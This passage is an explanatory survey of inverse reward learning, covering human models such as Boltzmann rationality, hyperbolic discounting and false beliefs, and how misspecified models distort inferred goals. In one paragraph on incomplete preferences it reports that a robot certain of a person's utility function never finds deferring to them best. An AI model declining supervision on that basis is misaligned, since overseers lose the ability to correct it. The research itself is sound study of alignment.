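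The policy already includes how anchoring changes what a person pays, though, so this detail alone does not make a reasonable pair longer than a degenerate one. The extra information would have to be about which part of the payment is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgements about this depend on much more than the behaviour. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. A particular decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it.

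These disagreements are not enough to establish the conjecture. If 1,024 pairs are all reasonable, specifying one of them takes ten extra bits and makes it 1,024 times less probable. But a robot that uses Bayes' rule adds up the probabilities of all 1,024, which cancels the penalty. The probability of the reasonable pairs as a group depends on how many bits it takes to specify what makes a pair reasonable, and we can't infer that number from disagreement over the details.

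Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for inferring what someone wants. The most explicit attempt, economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they prefer. But someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann present this record as indicative rather than conclusive. It is weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, so a short rule could exist without anyone having found it.

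One candidate for such a rule is that people make the best use of limited thinking power in the environments where their ancestors evolved. A short description of those environments and of the resources thinking uses might then explain many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to do. They also object that the approach depends on human goals being roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

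The conjecture seems likely to be true, and a designer should not rely on it being false. Even if a reasonable pair were the simplest, its sign-reversed version would be within c bits of it, and the robot would still be choosing between opposite goals based on how the language expresses a minus sign.

### Dependence on the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, and the conclusion is false in some languages. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language that encodes the reasonable pair as the single character "0" and every other pair as an extremely long string. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large.

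In prediction, a long enough sequence makes the constant negligible, but no amount of data does so for compatible pairs, because data cannot distinguish between them. The choice of language therefore permanently affects which pair counts as simplest.

The same problem affects formal measures of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed rating an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that this measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that determines which environments count as simple.

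Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions require only that the basic operations be short, a condition ordinary programming languages appear to meet. For these propositions not to apply, a designer would have to choose a language in which it is hard to state "the planner that always returns this policy" but easy to state what people want. Anyone who could design that language would already know how to recognise a reasonable pair, and would still be assuming what people want by building it into the definition of the language.

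### Charging for computation time

Some degenerate pairs are short but slow to run. If a person has ten possible actions, the greedy planner computes the reward of each one, and each computation runs the person's policy once, so the policy runs ten times when once would be enough. A prior that penalised slow programs might therefore favour other explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither makes any difference to the indifferent planner with zero reward. That planner never uses the reward function, so the planner and reward function together take about as long to run as the policy.

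The two greedy pairs need a trick, for which Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch a proof. They let the planner read the program that computes the reward function. A modified greedy planner checks whether this program has the form "run the policy and return 1 if the action matches", and if so, it extracts the policy and runs it once. For any other reward function it works as before, so it is still the greedy planner, but it now takes less time on this one. Sign reversal needs no trick, since changing the sign of a number takes almost no time.

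Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy pairs have very simple planners and the indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then divide the states by some simple test and use the indifferent planner in one set and the greedy planner in the other. Varying the test can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most suggestions of this sort come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from any understanding of planners and rewards.

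### Agents and devices

In some experiments, a preference for simplicity does favour goals over mechanical descriptions. Orseau and colleagues distinguish between a device, described by the output it gives for each input, and an agent, described by the function it optimises. A neural network that plays Go may be entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than its list of weights. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola.

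A test of the idea used a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An observer started with equal probabilities for the agent and device descriptions and updated them with Bayes' rule. When the triangle ran in circles, the observer was almost certain that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description became about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

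This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, even though a device description is much like their indifferent planner, because the observer does not count the length of the planning program. It works out the best route to each balloon in advance, so it counts only the two bits needed to name one of four goals, whereas naming one of the 4²⁴ deterministic devices takes 48. If the observer did count the program's length, and ignored running time, the advantage of the agent description would have a fixed limit. A device description can contain the planning program and the goal, so it is never longer than the agent description by more than a constant.

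Orseau and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest a prior that penalises running time. This creates the opposite problem, because the prior penalises devices for their computation but not agents for their planning, so everything may look like an agent. They propose compensating with an additional penalty on goals, for example by doubling the effective length of each one, but no observation determines the size of that penalty.

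The planner used by Orseau and colleagues takes a best action with some probability and otherwise chooses at random among the rest. Sign reversal never arises, because none of the four goals is to stay away from a balloon and no planner deliberately picks the worst action. The result can also change with the assumptions about goals. In one trajectory, the triangle headed towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. An observer who allowed for changes of goal concluded with near certainty that the triangle was an agent, but if the observer did not allow for them, the device description fitted better. The method replaces an unrestricted set of planners with a specific planner, a short list of goals and a rule about switching between them. Orseau and colleagues describe the resulting probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

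### Scoring a goal by how well the person pursues it

A more ambitious proposal comes from the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks how hard it would be to do as well as the agent at achieving a given goal. Leaving aside the agent's beliefs, which the full definition also has to account for, the score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)]

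where U is a utility function, which plays the role of a reward function, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π does. A policy scores highly if some simple goal exists that only complex policies could achieve as well. The inferred goal is the U that reaches the maximum or comes close to it.

This score rejects the explanations that a simplicity prior accepts. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the conjecture about reasonable pairs is true. The person's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, a sensible reward function R takes 1,000, and a policy that does nothing takes 10.

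| Reward function | Length of the whole pair | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of the reward | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible reward R | 13,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Its negative, −R | 13,000 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |
| Zero | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for doing what was done | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Negative of that reward | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | −9,990 |

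A simplicity prior would make the sensible pair 2³⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the degenerate ones, but the sensible reward gets the highest capability score. A reward for doing whatever the person did gets no advantage in this score, because its description is as long as that of the policy it explains. The negative of R scores badly because doing nothing would achieve it better than the person's actual behavior does.

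The score excludes sign reversal by assuming that people want the things they are good at getting. But a smoker who wants to quit may be very resourceful at finding cigarettes. "Get cigarettes" then scores well, because few simple policies would be as successful, while "stop smoking" scores badly, because doing nothing would achieve it better. A robot that relied on the score would fetch cigarettes. To infer that the smoker wants to quit, it would need a planner that accounts for addiction, which the designer would have to supply.

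Kosoy defends a version of this assumption by arguing that people who learn they are behaving irrationally tend to change what they do, unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the effort. She concludes that irrationality is better understood as a mixture of limited computation or information, random noise, and errors that disappear in the long run than as a basic fact about people's preferences. This may be right about many errors in arithmetic or planning, but it is harder to accept for the smoker, who already knows about the problem. Even if it is right, it is a claim about the human planner, and the theorem shows that such a claim cannot be established from behaviour alone.

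Other measures of agency also require input from the observer. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) requires the observer to propose a utility function and check how accurately it predicts a system's decisions. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* avoids choosing a goal by defining intelligence as success at things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. Makers of paperclips and makers of staples would both score well, so a robot could use the measure to learn that a person is capable, but not which of the two items the person wants.

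Kosoy's score also has technical problems. A reader objected in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a program which explicitly searches for the best action can be very short, so some highly capable agents would get low scores. For instance, a program that plays perfect Go by examining every possible game is short, although it would never finish in practice. Kosoy agreed and said she regards the version without computational limits as a toy model. A realistic version would penalize the use of computing resources, and somebody would have to decide how heavily to penalize each one.

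The choice of language matters less here than for a plain simplicity prior, but it still matters. Switching to another universal Turing machine changes the general score only by a constant. But to infer a goal, Kosoy first fixes the agent's beliefs, and the inferred goal can depend on which machine defines them. She hopes that the inferred goal becomes stable for highly capable agents, and notes that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

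Kosoy also conjectured that an optimal policy determines its utility function locally, up to harmless rescaling, but has since marked the conjecture as false. Setting the utility function to zero after some action that the agent never takes leaves the same policy optimal. The two functions differ only in situations the agent never enters, but an assistant with more options than the person could easily enter them. She thinks a modified conjecture may still be true.

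Even a successful version would be most reliable for people who hardly need help. Kosoy points out that one can presumably infer an agent's utility function exactly only in the limit where the agent is already optimal, which leaves nothing to improve. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. As a remedy, she suggests giving the assistant advantages that the person lacks, such as additional actions and observations or faster computation.

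## The rule that links a person's goals to their actions

The designer has to write down a rule for how people turn goals into actions, because a robot can't infer it from their behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations. In an assistance game, this rule is the human model, πᴴ(a | s, θ). *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more generally that every method of learning rewards from people includes a model of how they produce the data.

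Bayes' rule compares the probability of the observed action under different values of θ. Statisticians call a model used in this way a likelihood, and only the ratios between these probabilities affect the result. If two paperclips are five times as probable under θ = 0.9 as under θ = 0.1, seeing them multiplies the odds of 0.9 against 0.1 by five.

### Perfect optimality

The simplest human model is a person who always takes the best action. Under this model, each observation is very informative. For example, if the person considers only the value of the first move, their choice to make two paperclips rules out every θ below 1/2.

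But the model assumes the person never makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks θ is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the person makes one paperclip and one staple. This move is worth 1 point under both values, while the best move is worth 1.8. The model therefore gives the move zero probability under either value, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. If a person with θ = 0.9 makes two staples by accident, the robot becomes certain that θ = 0.1. Later evidence can never correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the previous probability that θ = 0.9, which is now zero.

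### Boltzmann rationality

The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a, θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′, θ))

Q is the long-run value of taking the action, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal. Between these extremes, the person makes worse mistakes less often.

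In the paperclip and staple game, two paperclips are worth 1.8 points if θ = 0.9 and 0.2 points if θ = 0.1. The denominator is the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is exp(1.8β) / exp(0.2β) = exp(1.6β). The table is for a robot that starts with even odds between the two values of θ.

| β | Chance of two paperclips if θ = 0.9 | Chance if θ = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio | Robot's mean for θ afterwards | Robot makes |
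|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 1 | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| 0.1 | 36% | 31% | 1.17 | 0.53 | 50 of each |
| 1 | 61% | 12% | 4.95 | 0.77 | 90 paperclips |
| 5 | 98% | 0.03% | about 2,980 | 0.90 | 90 paperclips |

With β = 0.1, the robot has to see the move twice before its mean passes 5/9 and it switches to ninety paperclips. With β = 5, one observation leaves it almost certain. Any positive β moves the robot's estimate in the same direction, and the size of β determines only how far. A negative β would reverse the direction, since at β = −1 the ratio is about 0.2. The designer rules out a person who prefers the worse option by requiring β to be positive, since no amount of observed behaviour could rule that person out.

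The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of β and the rewards. The paperclip game fixes the scale by making a paperclip and a staple together worth 1 point. If the designer had made them worth 100 points, β = 1 would describe a person who almost never makes a mistake.

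Companies that train AI systems on human preferences use the same formula to model which of two answers a person will prefer. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The paper proposes adjusting β to weight each comparison by how faithfully it is likely to reflect what people want, which requires someone to judge which comparisons are trustworthy.

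### Luce's axiom and McFadden's hidden reasons

The formula has two main origins, and they lead to different views of what the randomness is. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an assumption about consistency: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis gives a version of the argument in which the odds depend only on the difference in value d, through some function ψ(d). If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then multiplying the odds gives

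ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better options also get higher probabilities, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, and β is its rate of growth. The argument requires at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the difference would work. Luce's assumption therefore does not justify the exponential form for the pairwise comparisons that companies usually collect.

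The assumption fails when options resemble each other. Suppose the person can make paperclips on either of two identical machines, and the designer lists these as separate actions. With β = 1, the predicted chance that the person makes two paperclips rises from 61 to 75 per cent if θ = 0.9, and from 12 to 22 per cent if θ = 0.1. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.95 to 3.46, although the person's goals have not changed. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options and modelling the choice of group separately, but then the designer has to decide which actions are similar.

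The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1973 from a model in which people do not make mistakes. Each option has a value that the economist can estimate plus an extra amount, ε, that only the person knows, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the extra amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the choices an outside observer sees follow exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, with β equal to one divided by the spread of ε. Rawat and Rust describe how Rust extended this model from single choices to sequences of decisions.

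The same choice probabilities can come from mistakes or from reasons the robot can't see, and what the robot should do depends on which it is. With θ = 0.9 and β = 1, the person makes two staples about 12 per cent of the time. If these choices are mistakes, the person earns an average of 1.39 points from the first move, and a robot that took over and always made two paperclips would raise this to 1.8. If the person has hidden reasons, the average is 2.30 points once those reasons are included, and the same takeover would lower it to 1.8. Watching more of the person's choices would not tell the robot which case it is in.

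Rawat and Rust discuss two other readings. They note that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume the person directly likes randomness, and they doubt that anyone does. They also describe an account by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which people choose imperfectly because learning about the options takes effort, but they note that it covers only a single choice. On that account, a robot could help by supplying information and leaving the choice to the person.

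### Named biases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that the Boltzmann model assumes a person knows the value of every action perfectly, with randomness entering only when they choose. Real mistakes often happen earlier, during planning, and tend to go the same way each time. A designer can build a specific mistake of this kind into the human model.

One of these is myopia, which means planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. The person in the table above is completely myopic, because they consider only the two items they make themselves. Suppose they also expect the robot to respond to two paperclips with ninety more, to two staples with ninety more, and to one of each with fifty of each. Making two paperclips is then worth 82.8 points instead of 1.8 if θ = 0.9, and 9.2 instead of 0.2 if θ = 0.1. The likelihood ratio becomes exp(73.6β), which at β = 0.1 is about 1,570 instead of 1.17.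 Setting β therefore does little to determine what the robot infers from the person's choice unless the designer also specifies how far ahead the person looks.

Another is hyperbolic discounting, which *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds into a method for inferring preferences. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so they take $100 today. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so they would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead. An ordinary discount factor never produces such a reversal, because each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

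Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people with this bias. A naive person plans as if their future self will share their present view, while a sophisticated one foresees the change of mind. In one of their examples, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to an identical shop closer to where she began, so a robot without a model of temptation has to treat her route as noise. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

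Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of person fit a person's choices. From Alice's route it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

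Evans and colleagues checked this last inference against the judgement of 50 people, 54 per cent of whom thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Their other experiments support the model better. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the traveller liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's interpretations of behaviour match people's. The judges may be wrong about what somebody wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

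The method also requires the designer to decide what counts as a mistake. The formula multiplies a utility by a discount, and the program treats the utility as Alice's goal and the discount as her bias. A designer could instead treat the discounted value as the goal and conclude that Alice got what she wanted at every moment. Both descriptions predict the same route, but a robot using the first would help her avoid the doughnut shop, while a robot using the second would help her go in.

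A human model can combine several such elements. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modeling a person who sometimes follows habit and sometimes makes a Boltzmann choice, with possibly mistaken beliefs about what other people will do. Habitual actions are less informative about the person's goals. If the person in the paperclip game makes two paperclips out of habit half the time, and otherwise chooses with β = 1, the likelihood ratio for two paperclips falls from 4.95 to 1.43. Making two staples remains as informative as before, because the person never does it out of habit.

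### Good plans from false beliefs

Alice may instead have taken her route because she did not know about the closer doughnut shop. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the route without telling them anything about her, explanations of this sort ranked above temptation. A person with false beliefs may plan perfectly well and still do things that look foolish or perverse. If someone in the paperclip game has mixed up the buttons on the machine, they will make paperclips when they want staples. To the robot, they look the same as someone who always picks the worst option.

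*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a person whose beliefs about how the world responds to their actions may be wrong. The person chooses by a Boltzmann rule, but works out the value of each action from those beliefs rather than from the real dynamics. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly given how they expected the car to respond.

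Reddy and colleagues infer what a person believes their actions do by first watching them perform tasks whose goals are already known. They look for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have made most sense, then use these dynamics to infer goals in new tasks. One known task is not enough. If the goal is to reach a particular square on a grid, any behaviour fits a person who believes that every action leads straight to that square. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation, because the same belief has to account for the person's behaviour in all of them.

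In grid simulations, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from people with false beliefs because it assumed that they knew the real dynamics. It inferred accurate rewards once it used the beliefs learned by Reddy and colleagues' method. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this, and Reddy and colleagues connect its poor performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their own method succeeds because it is given the goals of the training tasks.

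They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. An assistant then took each action the player chose, worked out where the player expected it to lead, and fired whichever thruster would take the craft there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

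This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs it attributed to them. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower, and would also do better with a craft that responds more gently. The learned model had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say a larger one would need better ways of choosing between beliefs that fit equally well.

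### People who are still learning

In all of these models, a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people also find out what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who watches someone learn this way. The learner experiences the reward of each action, while the observer sees only the actions. What the observer can infer depends on what it assumes about how the person learns.

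A weak assumption is that the learner has vanishing regret, meaning that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then work out which action is best by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guesses lose at most 1 point more in total than the learner does.

However, the observer cannot recover the reward function. In the proof, a learner takes the first action every time. This learner has no regret if the first action is worth 1 and the others nothing, and also has no regret if every action is worth the same. Whatever the observer predicts will be badly wrong in one of these two cases, however long it watches.

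The stronger assumption is that the learner approaches Boltzmann behaviour. At each step they choose by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates converge on the true values. The observer can then run the formula backwards. If p(a) is the share of past choices that went to action a, its estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + c

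The constant c appears because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix c by assuming that they know the sum of the rewards. With c fixed, the observer's average error shrinks to zero as it sees more choices.

Suppose a person repeats the first move and settles into making two paperclips 61 per cent of the time, one of each 27 per cent and two staples 12 per cent. The three moves are worth 2θ, 1 and 2(1−θ), which always add up to 3. With β = 1, the formula gives values of about 1.8, 1 and 0.2, so θ is about 0.9. With β = 2, the same percentages give values of about 1.4, 1 and 0.6, so θ is about 0.7.

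An observer who assumes vanishing regret must instead conclude from these percentages that θ is 1/2, because a learner who keeps choosing all three moves can have vanishing regret only if the moves are equally good. The robot would then make fifty of each, whereas an observer who assumed Boltzmann behaviour with β = 1 would have it make ninety paperclips. Both observers have seen an unlimited number of choices, so they disagree only because they made different assumptions about the learner.

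The Boltzmann assumption lets the observer learn more because it makes mistakes informative. If people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, in a known proportion, then the frequency of each mistake reveals how serious it is. Vanishing regret limits only the total loss from mistakes, so their frequencies need not reveal anything about how much the learner values each of the worse options.

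An assistant whose options differ from the person's often needs to know more than the person's best action. Someone who always makes two paperclips might have any θ from 1/2 upwards. At θ = 0.9 the robot should make ninety paperclips, but at θ = 0.51 it should make fifty of each, which earns 50 points instead of the 45.9 from ninety paperclips. The Boltzmann assumption provides the extra information needed to tell these cases apart, but that information is reliable only if people make mistakes in the assumed pattern.

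### Conflicting goals that look like noise

People may also choose inconsistently because they have several goals and no settled way to trade one against another. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete, meaning that the person neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, published in December 2025, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon show that when a rational person with incomplete preferences is forced to choose, their choices look noisy.

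In their model, the person has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one decision to the next. Suppose the weight averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the person compares two flats. The first is 4 points better for comfort but 3 points worse for cost, so on average it is half a point ahead. Because the two goals favour different flats, small changes in the weight can reverse the choice, and the person picks the first flat only about 76 per cent of the time. If it were half a point better on both goals, its average lead would be the same, but the person would pick it every time.

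No single β fits both comparisons, because the first requires a value of about 2.3 and the second an infinite one. A robot with a fixed β would treat the person's hesitation over the first pair as ordinary unreliability. In the model of Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, this interpretation also affects whether the robot accepts supervision, because leaving the decision to a person is never the best option for a robot that is certain of their utility function and considers them unreliable.

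The formula has the same form as random error whose size depends on the pair of options, so this person could also be read as having a complete ranking, given by the average weight, and applying it unsteadily. But if the person regards no weight as correct, the average only summarizes their choices, and a robot that enforced it would settle a conflict that the person had left open.

As a remedy, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options. They point out that the preference data used to train AI systems usually does not allow this answer. The robot would then have to learn several utility functions instead of one, which is harder, and they expect the added uncertainty to make it hand decisions back to the person more often. It would also need to distinguish a real conflict from a difference too small for the person to notice, because people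 may answer "I can't choose" in either case.

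## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred goal

Nobody has a perfect model of how people act on their goals, so a designer needs to know how much the errors matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that a slightly wrong human model usually leads to only a slightly wrong reward function, in which case each improvement in the model would make the robot more useful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward function. These conclusions can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about how much the designer already knows.

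### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The person actually behaves according to some other function g. If their true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). The question is how far R′ can be from R\*. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

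- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so the observer's answer is never far from the truth.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the model would work if it were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are different functions.

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used an all-or-nothing standard instead of a distance. The inferred reward function had to have the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. For three common models of human behavior, they worked out which errors in the model still let the inferred reward function meet the standard.

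| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α |

The maximum-causal-entropy model is like the Boltzmann model, except that the person also gets a bonus, with weight α, for acting unpredictably at each later step. With α = 1, a choice among ten equally good actions carries a bonus of about 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of ten), so this person will often pass up a better path to reach that choice. A robot that mistakes one model for the other may rank policies wrongly, according to Skalse and Abate's results, although Hong and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

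The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes that are much more frequent than its formula predicts, or that follow a different pattern, as long as the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up most evenings breaks this condition, as does anyone else whose mistakes are habitual. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives the same condition as the limit of the Boltzmann assumption, and proposes learning from examples of flawed behaviour instead.

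### When a wrong β matters

A wrong β only rescales the rewards, so it does not change the ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the resulting loss. If the person's β is k times what the robot assumes, the bound is proportional to (k − 1)², so the bound for a 10 per cent error is a twenty-fifth of the bound for a 50 per cent error. The bound holds only if the rescaled rewards lie within the set that the robot considers.

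These results compare policies in the environment where the person acted, but an assistant usually has different options. In the paperclip and staple game, suppose a person with θ = 0.9 and β = 1 makes the first move many times, considering only its immediate value. A robot that assumes β = 8 estimates θ at 0.55. It still ranks the person's three moves correctly, but it makes fifty of each item instead of ninety paperclips, so the person gets 50 points instead of 81. For this person, the robot's choice changes only if the assumed β is more than 7.2 times the true value. For someone with θ = 0.6, the threshold is 1.8 times, although the loss is then only 4 points.

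Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that none of the three models of the person guarantees the correct optimal policy once the environment's dynamics change, even if the model is exactly right.

### How a tiny error can become a large one

In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a reward function with similar best policies. To check this, they needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Numerical distance is unsuitable because it is large between R and 1,000R, which rank all policies identically, and small between 0.001R and −0.001R, which rank them in opposite orders.

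Their 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions with STARC. This measure removes the parts of each function that never affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping, and rescales what is left to length 1. The distance is half the gap between the two rescaled functions. It is 0 if the reward functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured relative to the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies.

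Skalse and Abate proved the supposition wrong by this measure. For all three human models, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of 0.5 or more, except in environments where actions make no difference. They proved the same for errors in the dynamics.

Suppose, for example, that a person can go straight home, which is worth 1 point, or go by way of a bakery. The bakery route gives a reward of a on the first step and b on the second, so it is worth a + γb, where γ is the person's discount factor. The true values are a = 0, b = 2 and γ = 0.95, which make the route worth 1.9. The robot correctly infers 1.9 from how often the person chooses each route, but it assumes that γ is 0.9. It therefore accepts any a and b for which a + 0.9b = 1.9.

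One solution is a = 0 and b = 2.11, which is nearly right. Another is a = 100 and b = −109. Both fit the person's choices perfectly. But with the person's real discount factor, the second solution makes the bakery route worth −3.55, so if the designer later corrected γ to 0.95 without relearning the rewards, the robot would send the person straight home. Even with a closer guess of γ = 0.949, the robot could infer a = 950.9 and b = −1,000, which would have the same effect.

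Errors in the dynamics work in a similar way, because different rewards for the possible results of one action can have the same average. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person walks on a slippery grid where a step to the right leads right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these results. Another might give −1 for landing exactly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1. No one could distinguish the two from behaviour on the slippery grid. If the grid were not slippery and a step to the right always led right, the first would favour going right and the second would favour going left.

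Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst cases. A model fails their test if it fails for a single pair of reward functions, even if it works for almost all others. A prior that strongly favoured small rewards would keep the robot from inferring a = 950.9 and b = −1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might remove the pairs that cause failure, but the designer would have to be sure that the set still contained the true reward function.

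Another of their theorems shows that a human model cannot guarantee a small reward error if it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the rewards causes only a small change in the policy. This holds even when the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the large errors come from people who are nearly indifferent. In the paperclip game with β = 1, a person with θ = 0.501 makes two paperclips 33.4 per cent of the time, and a person with θ = 0.499 does so 33.3 per cent of the time. They rank the moves in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1, but confusing them would leave either of them almost no worse off.

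The theorem matters more if the person is unreliable rather than indifferent. Someone with θ = 0.9 and β = 0.0025 would choose each first move as often as the person with θ = 0.501, but would care a great deal which item the robot made.

Even an observer with exactly the right model of a person can fail to identify the best policy if that person discounts hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that such a person's behaviour does not, in general, contain enough information to identify it.

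### When better models guarantee better inferences

Hong and colleagues study an observer that picks the θ under which the person's recorded actions are most probable. They measure the error in the inferred goal by the squared distance between the estimated and true θ. For the error in the human model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another and is 0 if the two are identical.

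When actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, even a tiny error in the model of the person can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong goal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible.

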